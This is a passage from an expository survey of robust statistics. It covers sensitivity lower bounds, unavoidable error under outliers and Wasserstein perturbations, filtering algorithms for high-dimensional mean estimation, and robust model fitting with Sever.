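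The classical Cramér–Rao bound says how small the variance of an unbiased estimator can be, unbiased meaning correct on average. García Trillos and colleagues prove a counterpart for sensitivity, extending earlier versions of the result. Suppose the unknown quantity θ rises by a small amount t. The cheapest way, measured by W2, to turn the old distribution of readings into the new one moves each reading x by about tΦ(x), for some function Φ that depends on the model. (This Φ is unrelated to the normal probabilities above.) Let J be the average of Φ(x)². An unbiased estimator must rise by t on average when the readings move in this way, so

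E [ Σ (∂T/∂xᵢ) Φ(xᵢ) ] = 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the left-hand side is at most S(T) · nJ. Hence

S(T) ≥ 1/(nJ).

When θ is the centre of the distribution, raising it by t moves every reading by t. Then Φ = 1, J = 1, and the bound is 1/n, which the sample mean attains. The mean attains this bound for any error distribution that has a density and a finite variance, but it attains the classical bound on variance only when the errors are normal.

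In general, an unbiased estimator attains the bound exactly only in models where Φ(x) is the derivative of some fixed function of x, multiplied by a factor that depends only on θ. The best estimator is then the average of that function over the sample. For example, if θ stretches the readings instead of shifting them, Φ(x) = x/θ and the fixed function is x², so the average of the squared readings is the least sensitive unbiased estimator of its own expected value. *On the attainment of the Wasserstein-Cramer-Rao lower bound* (Nishimori and Matsuda, 2025) derives an equivalent condition by a different geometric route.

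Outside such models, García Trillos and colleagues choose the θ whose distribution is closest to the sample in W2. For one-dimensional data, and under smoothness conditions, this attains the bound as the sample grows. Their theorem for higher dimensions needs conditions so restrictive that, they say, it covers no case of interest. However, a one-step correction to a reasonable first estimate works in many higher-dimensional models.

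An estimator with low variance can still have high sensitivity. Suppose the readings are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ. The largest reading is the maximum likelihood estimator, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. Its variance falls like θ²/n², which is exceptionally fast, but its sensitivity is 1 because it depends on a single reading. Twice the sample mean has variance θ²/(3n) and sensitivity 4/n. The W2 method produces an average that gives larger readings more weight, and its sensitivity approaches the lower bound of 3/n.

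The new measure is also related to Hampel's local-shift sensitivity. For many estimators, n · S approaches the average squared slope of the influence function, whereas the local-shift sensitivity is the maximum slope. For Huber's estimator on normal data, the average squared slope is 0.821 × 1.22² = 1.22, so its sensitivity is 22% above the lower bound. Low sensitivity does not guarantee a high breakdown point, since the mean has the lowest possible sensitivity and a breakdown point of 0.

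Both papers use the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, to compare the mean with the median. The median is the maximum likelihood estimator here, and with standard deviation σ its variance is about σ²/(2n), half the mean's σ²/n. The sensitivities run the other way: 1/n for the mean and 1/2 or 1 for the median. (García Trillos and colleagues print 2/n for the mean in this example, but their own definition gives 1/n.)

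The median's sensitivity of 1 applies to noise smaller than the gaps between neighbouring readings. Larger noise keeps changing which reading is in the middle, and some of it then cancels in the median too. Nishimori and Matsuda calculate that, in this case, noise of standard deviation ρ adds ρ²/n to the variance of the mean and, for large samples and small ρ, about 2σρ/(√π · n) to the variance of the median. Both additions shrink as n grows, but the median's is proportional to ρ instead of ρ², so it is much larger when the noise is slight.

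The median can still be more accurate than the mean, even though it is more sensitive to the noise. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the noise raises the mean's variance by 1%, from 0.00100 to 0.00101, and the median's by about a quarter, from 0.00050 to 0.00062, so the median remains clearly the better estimator. Under the exact density of the noisy readings, the mean overtakes the median only when the noise reaches about 0.44 of the clean data's standard deviation.

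## The error that no estimator can avoid

No estimator can avoid all the error that corruption causes, even one without the weaknesses of the mean, the median and the compromises between them. Suppose two clean distributions P₁ and P₂ have different values θ₁ and θ₂ of the unknown quantity, and an adversary can corrupt both into the same distribution P′. The analyst sees only data from P′, so an estimator gives the same estimate whether the true value is θ₁ or θ₂. That estimate must be off by |θ₁ − θ₂|/2 or more in one of the two cases. A larger sample does not help, since it also comes from P′.

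The argument works for almost any unknown quantity. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) applies it to an unknown Wasserstein distance between two distributions.

### The modulus of continuity

The strongest limit comes from the pair whose values of θ differ most. Which pairs count depends on what the analyst knows about the clean data. Call a distribution admissible if the clean data could follow it; an analyst might, for example, admit every normal distribution with variance 1. The modulus of continuity is then

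m(r) = the largest |θ(P₁) − θ(P₂)| over admissible P₁ and P₂ at distance r or less.

An adversary who can move a distribution by up to r can corrupt any two distributions at distance 2r into the same distribution, halfway between them. This halfway distribution is an equal mixture of the two for total variation, and for a Wasserstein distance it is obtained by moving each point of one distribution halfway towards its partner in the best coupling. The unavoidable error is therefore at least m(2r)/2.

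*The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals* (Donoho and Liu, 1988) showed that minimum distance estimators come close to this limit. Such an estimator picks the admissible distribution nearest to the data and reports its θ. With unlimited data, the chosen distribution and the true one both lie within r of P′, so they are within 2r of each other. The error is then at most m(2r), a bound that Zhu and colleagues state for general distances. In principle, the modulus therefore determines the best achievable error to within a factor of two, but in high dimensions, finding the nearest distribution can take far too long.

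### Normal data with 5% outliers

In Huber's model the adversary only mixes in false readings, which changes the condition slightly. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) uses pairs of clean distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). At exactly that distance, the common corrupted distribution has density (1 − ε) · max(p₁, p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two clean densities. Wherever one density is below the other, the false readings make up the difference.

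Take ε = 0.05 and two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −b and b. Their total variation distance is 2Φ(b) − 1, so the condition becomes

2Φ(b) − 1 = 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526,

which gives b = 0.066. No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.066. This is also the most that 5% of added outliers can move the median, so the median is exactly optimal here. If the adversary can remove good readings as well, the same calculation with a distance of 2ε = 0.1 gives 0.126, again the median's worst case.

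The false readings behind this limit are hard to recognize. If the true centre is −0.066, they all lie above 0, they average about 1.25, and about one in a hundred exceeds 3. The variance of the whole data set is about 1.05, compared with 20 in case A of the running example. False readings at 20 move the median just as far, but an analyst could spot and delete them.

### How the tails set the limit

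The figure of 0.066 relies on knowing that the clean data are normal. Suppose the analyst knows only that their variance is at most 1. The clean data may then contain rare extreme readings of their own. Compare these two distributions:

- P₁ puts every reading at 0.
- P₂ puts 95% of the readings at 0 and 5% at 1/√0.05 = 4.47. Its variance is 0.95 and its mean is √0.05 = 0.224.

Adding 5% of false readings at 4.47 turns P₁ into P₂, so the unavoidable error is at least 0.112. A symmetric version of the example roughly doubles this bound. Suppose 90% of the observed readings are 0, 5% are −4.48 and 5% are 4.48. Either outer group could be the false one, so the clean mean could be −0.236 or 0.236. Any estimate misses at least one of these values by 0.236 or more.

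A fraction ε of readings at distance R shifts the mean by εR, so the error depends on how large R can be while the readings could still be genuine. If the k-th moment (the average of |x|ᵏ) is bounded, R can be of order ε^(−1/k), which makes the error of order ε^(1−1/k). If the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, R can only be of order √log(1/ε). Pittas and Pensia give the corresponding rates in any dimension, which the table below lists without constant factors. The two middle rows assume a known covariance matrix.

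| What the analyst knows about the clean data | Order of the unavoidable error | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly normal, variance 1 | ε | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.087 | 0.0026 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.0056 |
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.22 | 0.032 |

With no restriction on the tails, R can be anything, and no estimator of the mean can guarantee a finite error.

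### Local perturbation of the mean

A local perturbation can make any distribution with a finite mean identical to a copy shifted by 2ρ, by moving every reading in each by ρ towards the other. Their means differ by 2ρ, so every estimator has an error of at least ρ on one of them. Chao and Dobriban use this pair to derive a lower bound for any family of shifted distributions. The perturbation moves the sample mean by at most ρ, so with unlimited data the best guarantee is exactly ρ under W1, W2, W∞ or the directional budget.

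A Wasserstein budget limits how far the readings move on average, so neither half of this argument needs an assumption about the tails. A total variation budget doesn't limit this distance, so bounding the damage from outliers requires such an assumption.

For other quantities, the tails can matter under local perturbation too. Let P₁ have every reading at 0, and let P₂ have 1% of its readings at 10 and the rest at 0. The W1 distance between them is only 0.1, but their variances are 0 and 0.99. With a W1 budget of 0.1, an analyst who knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 can therefore be wrong about it by almost 0.5. The W2 distance between P₁ and P₂ is 1.0, well over that budget. A W2 budget of ρ changes the root-mean-square size of the readings by at most ρ. If the mean is known to be 0 and the variance is at most 1, the estimated variance then changes by at most 2ρ + ρ², or 0.21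 for ρ = 0.1, regardless of the tails.

### What a finite sample adds

Even without corruption, the best estimate of the mean of n normal observations with d coordinates of variance 1 has an error of order √(d/n). Chen and colleagues prove that under Huber contamination the unavoidable error is at least of the order of the larger of two terms:

- the best error achievable from n clean observations
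- the modulus at distance ε/(1 − ε)

*Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (2021) derives a similar lower bound for W1 perturbations and applies it to means, covariances and regression. Chao and Dobriban extend it to general distances.

The table below gives the rates for both models, again without constant factors. The sum of two terms has the same order as the larger term.

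| Quantity | Fraction ε of outliers | W2 perturbation of size ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, normal data | √(d/n) + ε | √(d/n) + ρ |
| Mean, variance at most 1 in every direction | √(d/n) + √ε | √(d/n) + ρ |
| Covariance matrix, normal data | √(d/n) + ε | √(d/n) + ρ |
| Linear regression, normal errors | √(d/n) + ε | √(d/n) + ρ |
| Density at a point, smoothness β | n^(−β/(2β+1)) + ε^(β/(β+1)) | n^(−β/(2β+1)) + a term between ρ^(2β/(2β+1)) and ρ^(β/(β+2)) |

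In the second row, the known guarantee under outliers has an extra factor of √log d in its sampling term. The covariance row gives the largest error in the variance along any direction, for data with known mean zero and bounded variance. The ρ in that row comes from the same kind of pair as before. Normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 1.2 can both be rescaled to 1.1 with a root-mean-square movement of 0.1. Their variances are 1 and 1.44, so the unavoidable error is at least half the difference, which is 0.22, or about 2ρ.

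The regression row measures the typical error in the predictions. Outliers may have false inputs as well as false responses, whereas Chao and Dobriban keep the inputs fixed and perturb only the responses, so the entry for local perturbation does not cover errors in the inputs.

### Why a density is harder to protect

The density at a point x₀ is the only quantity in the table whose rate depends on smoothness under both models. When β = 1, the density's slope is bounded, say by 1. Raising the density at x₀ by h then requires a triangular bump about 2h wide, which contains a fraction h² of the data. Outliers can supply a fraction ε, so h can reach about √ε. An estimator that counts the readings in a window of width √ε around x₀ has an error of this order, because false readings can raise the estimated density by at most ε/√ε = √ε.

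For local perturbation the exact rate is less clear. Chao and Dobriban's two bounds apply to independent shifts that leave the density equally smooth. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the bounds put the unavoidable error between about 0.01 and 0.1. They suspect that the lower bound is too low, and the bump calculation supports this. Where the density is around 1, building a bump of height h means moving the readings within about h of x₀ by roughly h² each. The root-mean-square movement over all the data is then about h^2.5, which equals 0.001 when h is about 0.06. A barely noticeable perturbation can therefore change the density at a point by a fair amount, much as a small W1 budget could shift the median.

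### When more data stop helping

The sampling term shrinks as n grows, and the corruption term does not. For the mean under local perturbation they are equal when √(d/n) = ρ, or

n = d/ρ².

With d = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this gives n = 10,000. The two terms add up to 0.2. Collecting a hundred times as many observations reduces the total only to 0.11, and no amount of data brings it below 0.1.

With 5% outliers in normal data of the same dimension, the terms are equal at n = d/ε² = 40,000. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, they are equal at n = d/ε = 2,000. Extra data stops helping much sooner when tails are heavier, because the unavoidable error is larger. These sample sizes are rough, since the rates omit constant factors.

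The same equation also shows that the rate for the mean stays the same as for clean data as long as the number of outliers is at most of order √(dn), as Chen and colleagues find. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 1,000 outliers, or a tenth of the data, up to a constant factor.

### A general recipe under Huber contamination

Establishing a rate requires both a lower bound and an estimator that achieves it. The minimum distance estimator does not carry over directly to samples, because the total variation distance between a sample and a continuous distribution is always 1. For learning a whole distribution, *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) instead measures the distance to the sample with the outlier-robust Wasserstein distance.

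Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, use a tournament instead. They first make a finite list of candidate distributions, with every admissible distribution within total variation δ of at least one candidate. For each pair of candidates, they find the set A of values where the first has the higher density and compare the share of readings in A with the share each candidate predicts. The candidate with the closer prediction wins. The estimate is the candidate with the most wins.

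A false reading affects a comparison only by being inside or outside A, so outliers can change the share by at most about ε, however extreme they are. If two candidates are more than 2ε apart, the probabilities of choosing wrongly when one or the other is true add up to at most

4 · exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2),

where TV is the total variation distance between them. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and centres 0.51 apart have TV = 0.2. With n = 1,000 and 5% outliers, the bound is 2.7%.

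A longer list has a candidate closer to the truth, but it also requires more comparisons, each of which can go wrong. If N(δ) is the length of the list, the squared error in total variation is of the order of the larger of

min over δ of [log N(δ)/n + δ²] and ε².

The first term is the usual rate for clean data, and under mild conditions no estimator can improve on the larger of the two terms. Older tests built on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, would give ε instead of ε². The tournament also works without knowing ε, but it is mainly a theoretical tool because the list of candidates becomes enormous in high dimensions.

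When the error is equivalent to total variation distance, the corruption term is ε. In linear regression where only s of the d coefficients are nonzero, the error is then of order √(s · log(ed/s)/n) + ε, with e ≈ 2.718. Other ways of measuring error can change the power of ε or the factor in front of it. Sparse principal component analysis looks for a few directions of unusually high variance that involve only some of the coordinates. Its corruption term is ε/λ, where λ is the excess variance in those directions, so the term is five times as large for λ = 0.2 as for λ = 1.

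### Where the two-point argument falls short

Combining the modulus with the rate for clean data gives a lower bound that is valid but can be too low. Chao and Dobriban found an example with readings spread uniformly between θ − 1/2 and θ + 1/2. The best estimator for clean data averages the smallest and largest readings. Its typical error is about 0.7/n, far below the usual 1/√n, because the distribution has sharp edges. Under independent W2 perturbations of size ρ, the modulus adds only a term of order ρ.

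An adversary can do more damage by blurring the edges. To blur them over a width τ, only a fraction of about τ of the readings has to move, each by about τ. This costs ρ² ≈ τ³, so a small budget pays for a fairly wide blur. The blurred distribution is still centred at θ, and with unlimited data an analyst could still find its centre. With a finite sample, however, the extreme readings no longer locate the edges so precisely. Chao and Dobriban apply the Cramér–Rao bound to the blurred distribution and obtain a typical error of at least

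0.78 · ρ^(1/3)/√n.

For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.0001, this is 0.00036. The modulus is 0.0001 and the clean-data error is 0.00007, so combining them in the usual way gives a value that is too small by a factor of more than three. At ρ = 1/n, this factor grows like n^(1/6).

Chao and Dobriban's best guarantee for the same n and ρ is about 0.003, which the sample mean achieves, so the true minimum could be between 0.00036 and 0.003. They conjecture that when ρ is between about n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), it is better to average the k-th smallest and k-th largest readings, with k growing like ρ^(4/3)n².

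## Estimators for a few arbitrary outliers

For a single quantity measured with normally distributed errors, no estimator limits the error caused by outliers better than the median. The problem is harder with many coordinates, because outliers can move the mean a long way even when none of them looks unusual on its own.

Suppose each data point has d = 100 independent coordinates, all normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the true mean is a sum of 100 squares that average 1, so a typical point lies about √100 = 10 from the true mean, and nearly all lie between 8 and 12 from it. An adversary replaces 5% of the points with (1, 1, …, 1). These false points are also at distance 10, so a rule that discards distant points will not remove them. But they all lie in the same direction, so they move the sample mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With 10,000 coordinates, the same attack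 moves it by 5.

False points at distance 10 in random directions would be even harder to recognize, but they would do little harm. In a sample of n = 40,000, 2,000 such points mostly cancel out and move the mean by only about 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an estimator only has to find groups of outliers that push the mean the same way, rather than every outlier.

### Medians in many dimensions

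The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. In the example it is off by 0.066 in every coordinate, just as in one dimension. The 100 errors together give a distance of 0.066 × √100 = 0.66. This is worse than the mean's 0.5, but the mean's error would keep growing if the adversary moved the false points farther out, and the median's would not.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has the same weakness. Every data point pulls on it with equal force. The false points all pull in one direction, while the good points surround it at a distance of about √d, so their pulls still nearly cancel after a small displacement. The median settles about 0.05√d from the centre, or 0.53 here.

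Tukey's median avoids the factor √d. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Chen and colleagues prove that for ε below 1/5, Tukey's median achieves the best possible rate under Huber contamination, √(d/n) + ε. It can tolerate √d times as many outliers as the coordinate-wise median, which tolerates only about √n before its rate gets worse than on clean data.

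The deepest point is defined using infinitely many directions, and finding it is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that is fast on every data set is very unlikely to exist. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a simpler method that takes the median along each of a finite set of directions and combines the results, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d, and 2ᵈ is already about 10³⁰ when d = 100. Pittas and Pensia note that the multivariate trimmed mean, which is also optimal, takes exponential time too.

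The ordinary sample mean can work well even when the data have many coordinates. If each data point is a list of proportions, such as the vote shares in one constituency, no two points can be more than √2 apart. Rigging five per cent of the results therefore moves the mean by at most about 0.07, however many candidates there are. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* proves that the sample mean has the best possible rate for such data.

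### Outliers that move the mean also raise the variance

Efficient estimators became possible in 2016 through a simple observation about variance. If a fraction ε of outliers moves the mean by Δ in some direction, those outliers must lie Δ/ε from the true mean in that direction on average. They therefore add at least

ε · (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the average squared distance from the true mean. In the example this is 0.25/0.05 = 5. Measured from the shifted mean it is 4.75, and the good points contribute another 0.95, so the variance in the direction of the outliers rises from 1 to 5.7.

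The analyst does not know this direction but can find it quickly by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. This eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. For 40,000 clean points with 100 coordinates, random variation alone gives a top eigenvalue of about 1.1, so an eigenvalue of 5.7 stands out clearly.

A large variance reveals a problem, but an estimator also needs the converse: if no direction has a large variance, the mean must be accurate. This requires the good points to behave well even after the adversary has deleted some of them. The formal condition is called stability. A set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if, for every direction v of length 1 and every subset S′ containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

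- the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ lies between −δ and δ, and
- the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

For a very large normal sample and ε = 0.05, the smallest possible δ is about 0.11. Deleting the lowest 5% of the points along a direction raises the mean in that direction by 0.109. Deleting the 5% farthest from the centre along the same direction lowers the average square from 1 to 0.76. This change of 0.24 equals δ²/ε when δ is about 0.11.

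Now let the adversary corrupt a stable set, and suppose that the largest variance in any direction is 1 + λ. Call the distance between the mean of the surviving good points and the mean of the false points D. Along the line joining these two means, the total variance is

(1 − ε) · (variance of the good points) + ε · (variance of the false points) + ε(1 − ε)D².

Stability keeps the variance of the good points close to 1 or above, and the middle term cannot be negative, so D is at most of order √(λ/ε) + δ/ε. The false points move the mean by εD. The error of the mean is therefore at most of order

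δ + √(ελ).

With λ = 4.7, the second term is 0.48, close to the actual shift of 0.5. If λ is no larger than about δ²/ε, the total error is of order δ. The task is then to remove points until the variance in every direction is near 1, without losing too many good points.

### Filtering

Filtering removes suspicious points in rounds. In the form Diakonikolas and Kane call universal, which relies only on stability, one round goes as follows, with the figures for the example in which 2,000 of 40,000 points are false:

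1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points. The mean is 0.5 away from the true centre.
2. Find the top eigenvector and its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 5.7, and the eigenvector points along (1, 1, …, 1).
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold of 1 plus a multiple of δ²/ε, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise give each point a score, the square of its distance from the current mean along the eigenvector. Each false point scores 9.5² = 90. The good points score 1.25 on average, and even the most extreme of them only about 20.
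5. Keep the εn highest scores and set the others to zero. Draw a random number between 0 and the highest score, remove every point that scores at least that much, and start again.

Here the 2,000 false points have the highest scores, all equal, so the first round removes every one of them. The covariance of the other 38,000 points has a top eigenvalue of about 1.1, so filtering stops. The remaining error is sampling noise of about 0.05.

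A cleverer adversary spreads the false points out, so that some good points have higher scores than some false ones and filtering removes them too. Filtering still works because, on average, each round removes at least as many false points as good ones. By the definition of variance, the scores add up to n(1 + λ), and the good points contribute only slightly more than n, so most of the excess λn comes from the false points. Stability also guarantees that no group of εn good points has a very large total score, so at least half of the score kept in step 5 belongs to false points.

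The number of missing good points plus the number of remaining false points starts at no more than 2εn, and its expected value never rises, so with probability at least 2/3 the total never exceeds 6εn. Each round removes at least the point with the highest score, so filtering must stop, and when it does, the bound above gives an error of order δ. For ε = 0.05, this argument allows the loss of up to 30% of the good points, far more than in the example. The proof's threshold of 1 + 8δ²/ε, or about 2.9, is also loose. False points at distance 6.4 would stay just under it and move the mean by 0.32. The guarantee describes how the error depends on ε and d, but its constants are too loose to predict the error on a particular data set.

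A filter has to remove some good points. An earlier filter, designed for learning linear classifiers, removed only points certain to be outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

One way to remove points is to delete each independently with probability proportional to its score, which makes failure very unlikely in large samples. Another is to reduce the points' weights instead of deleting them, which is deterministic but may take as many as εn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that, with random thresholds, a few rounds were usually enough on real data with planted outliers.

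An adversary can slow filtering by placing groups of outliers in many different directions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes a fast filter that chooses a random direction of large variance in each round, so the adversary cannot arrange the outliers to avoid it. The number of rounds then grows only as a power of log(d/ε).

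### How accurate filtering is

The error depends on δ, which depends on the tails of the clean data. The table gives orders of magnitude without constants or logarithmic factors in the sample size.

| Clean data | Error from outliers | Sample size | For d = 100, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than normal, covariance known | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 40,000 |
| Bounded k-th moments, covariance known | ε^(1−1/k) | d/ε^(2−2/k) | 8,900 for k = 4 |
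| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | d/ε | 2,000 |

None of these errors grows with the dimension, and each has the same order as the unavoidable error for its class of data. In the last row, the clean sample may contain extreme points of its own that make it unstable. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) relies only on the large stable subset that such a sample still contains. Pittas and Pensia prove that every stability-based algorithm also tolerates local perturbations in addition to the outliers.

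A guarantee that holds with probability 2/3 is weak for a single data set. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that filtering has a much stronger guarantee, with an error bound that rises only slowly as the allowed probability of failure shrinks. If the analyst first divides the data into groups and filters the group averages, the bound has the same form as the one for the sample mean of clean normal data, which is the best possible.

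The first two rows require a known covariance matrix, because when it is unknown, outliers can shift the mean without making any variance look too large. Suppose the clean variance in some direction is 0.5, but the analyst knows only that it is at most 1. If 5% of the points are false and lie at distance 3.3 from the clean mean in that direction, they move the mean by 0.165 and raise the variance to just under 1.

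For normal data, the analyst can avoid this by estimating the covariance matrix first. Once the data have mean zero, that matrix is the average of the products xxᵀ, so filtering can estimate it too, given a bound on how much these products vary. For normal data, any upper bound on the covariance gives such a bound. Diakonikolas and Kane start with twice the sample covariance, which works because outliers can hardly shrink a covariance, though they can inflate it a great deal. Each estimate then gives a tighter bound for the next, until the relative error is of order ε log(1/ε).

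### What efficient algorithms apparently cannot do

For normal data with known covariance, the unavoidable error is of order ε, but filtering achieves only order ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) give evidence in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that no fast algorithm can achieve the smaller error when the adversary can delete good points as well as add false ones.

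Their result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual data points and instead use approximate averages of functions over the distribution, choosing each function after seeing the previous average. Filtering is one example, since means, covariances and the share of points above a threshold are all averages. Any such algorithm that achieves an error of order ε needs a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε. In the proof, the corruption lies along one unknown direction, where the low-order moments match those of a standard normal distribution. Averages of simple functions therefore reveal almost nothing unless the algorithm happens to test a direction close to the right one.

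The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind, but according to the paper, all known algorithms with meaningful guarantees for these problems are statistical-query algorithms or easy to rewrite as such. The loss is modest, since the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.7 for ε = 0.05 and 2.6 for ε = 0.001.

In Huber's model, the gap disappears because the adversary can only add points. If it can't delete good points, it can't move the mean as far without raising the variance. Suppose it wants to keep the variance in the direction of the shift at exactly 1. If it can only add false points, the good points still contribute 0.95 to the variance, so the false points can be at most 1.03 from the centre, which moves the mean by 0.05. If it can also delete the 5% of good points farthest from the centre, the remaining good points contribute only 0.72. The false points can then be up to 2.4 from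 the centre, which moves the mean by 0.12.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) used this difference to reach an error of order ε in polynomial time. Its algorithm looks for a group of about log(1/ε) directions in which the variance is slightly too high, and removes points whose combined distance across those directions is too large. A point's squared distance over many directions is more predictable than its distance along one, so smaller deviations can be detected. When only a few such directions are left, the algorithm searches them exhaustively and uses the ordinary mean in the others. The 2023 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues achieves the same error with about d/ε² observations and a running time almost proportional to the size of the data set.

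Stronger restrictions on the outliers can help further. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) assumes that each outlier comes from a shifted copy of the clean distribution. The error may then shrink to zero as the sample grows. In Huber's model, the worst outliers for estimating a normal mean all lie on one side of a sharp boundary, which shifted copies of the normal distribution are too smooth to reproduce. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) uses another restricted model, in which more than half of the data may be corrupt. Its algorithm first makes a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. For each pair of candidates, it then estimates the mean along the line through them and eliminates the one farther from that estimate.

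Efficient algorithms may also need more data. Suppose only s of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero. With unlimited computation, about s · log(d/s)/ε² observations are enough to estimate the mean despite the outliers, but the known efficient algorithms need about s² · log(d/s)/ε². For s = 10, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is roughly 28,000 against 280,000. Without outliers, a fast algorithm needs only the smaller number. Statistical-query lower bounds again suggest that no efficient algorithm can close the gap.

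There is also a gap when the covariance matrix is unknown, because filtering with bounded fourth moments then guarantees an error of √ε rather than ε^(3/4), which is about twice as large for ε = 0.05. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) proves its lower bounds for efficient algorithms even in Huber's weaker model.

Sum-of-squares algorithms can do better for some kinds of data. They check that the remaining points have small higher moments in every direction by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which reduces the check to a large optimization problem. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) applies them to log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal and the Laplace. For a chosen m, the error relative to the unknown covariance is of order m · ε^(1−1/m). The algorithm needs (md/ε)^(Cm) sample points for some constant C. Even if C were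 1, that would be more than 10²² points for m = 4, d = 100 and ε = 0.001.

### Reweighting without knowing the tails

Most stability-based algorithms need to know in advance how heavy the tails are, because δ sets the stopping rule. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) remove this requirement in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*. They give every point a weight of at most 1/(n − k), where k is slightly larger than the number of outliers, and adjust the weights to make the largest variance in any direction small. The cap prevents the algorithm from discarding more than the equivalent of k points.

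This optimization problem is not convex, because changing the weights also changes the mean from which the variance is measured. A method that improves the weights gradually could therefore get stuck at a bad solution. Oliveira and colleagues show that this does not happen while k/n is below 1/3. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had earlier found solutions arbitrarily far from the best one when the fraction of outliers is 1/3 or more, and all four methods that Oliveira and colleagues tested also deteriorated at that point.

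When the covariance is known, or the variance is the same in every direction, the methods reach the best rate for whatever moments the clean data have. Otherwise the error again includes the √ε term. The sampling error depends on the sum of the variances and not directly on d. If one coordinate has variance 1 and 99 others have variance 0.01, the sum is 1.99, and the sampling error is about the same as with two coordinates of variance 1.

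Each step computes only one top eigenvector, but many steps may be needed. For three of the four methods, the bound on the numerical part of the error falls like T^(−1/4) after T steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. The fourth method's bound falls like T^(−1/2), but each step takes more work and one setting depends on the size of the clean variance.

All four still need an upper limit on the number of outliers. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) examines regions meant to contain the true mean with a given probability when no such limit is available. It attributes the computational difficulty of finding these regions to having to adapt to an unknown ε.

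### From means to fitted models

Many learning methods choose parameters w that minimize an average loss over the training data. The gradient of a point's loss describes how that loss changes with w, and at the minimum these gradients average to zero. Outliers can therefore distort the fit only through the average gradient. One robust approach replaces this average with a filtered mean at every step of the optimization, but filtering that often is slow.

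*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs less computation. It fits the model to all the data in the usual way, computes each point's gradient at the fitted parameters, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then scores each point by the squared deviation of its gradient in that direction and removes the points that score above a random threshold. It repeats these steps on the remaining points until a round removes none.

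The same variance argument applies to gradients. Suppose 5% of the points are false, and the gradients of the good points average g at the fitted parameters. All the gradients together average to zero, so those of the false points must average −19g. This makes the variance along g at least 19 times the squared length of g, so outliers that distort the fit also make the variance visibly large. If the good gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, apart from any error in the fitting itself.

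When the loss is convex, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum, so the guarantee applies to the quality of the model. The guarantee is much weaker for a neural network, because the gradient can be small even when the model is poor, and we can infer little from it about deliberate poisoning.

The paper tested Sever on two data sets with planted outliers. On Enron emails with 1% false training examples, Sever misclassified 7.4% of the test emails, compared with 13.4–20.5% for other outlier detectors and 3% for a model trained on clean data. In a drug-design regression task with 10% outliers, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51–2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for training on clean data. Sever's error rate on the emails was still more than double that of the model trained on clean data, and its lead over the best alternative in the drug task was small.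 The experiments also showed that discarding points with a large loss is not enough, because coordinated outliers can pull the model so far towards themselves that their loss is lower than that of the real data.

Linear regression allows sharper results. Filtering gradients gives an error of order √ε in the coefficients if the inputs have bounded fourth moments. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) filters only the inputs to find a stable subset, then fits the regression to it. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) reduce regression to mean estimation for normal inputs and noise of standard deviation σ. They select data points by their response y so that the selected inputs are nearly normal, with a mean proportional to the unknown coefficients. Their mean-estimation algorithm then gives an error of order σε under Huber contamination, which no earlier polynomial-time method had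 achieved.

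## Estimators for small perturbations of every point

An analyst can often keep using the sample mean when every point is perturbed slightly, but has to replace it when the data contain outliers. Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean is exactly minimax under W2 perturbations, meaning that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error.

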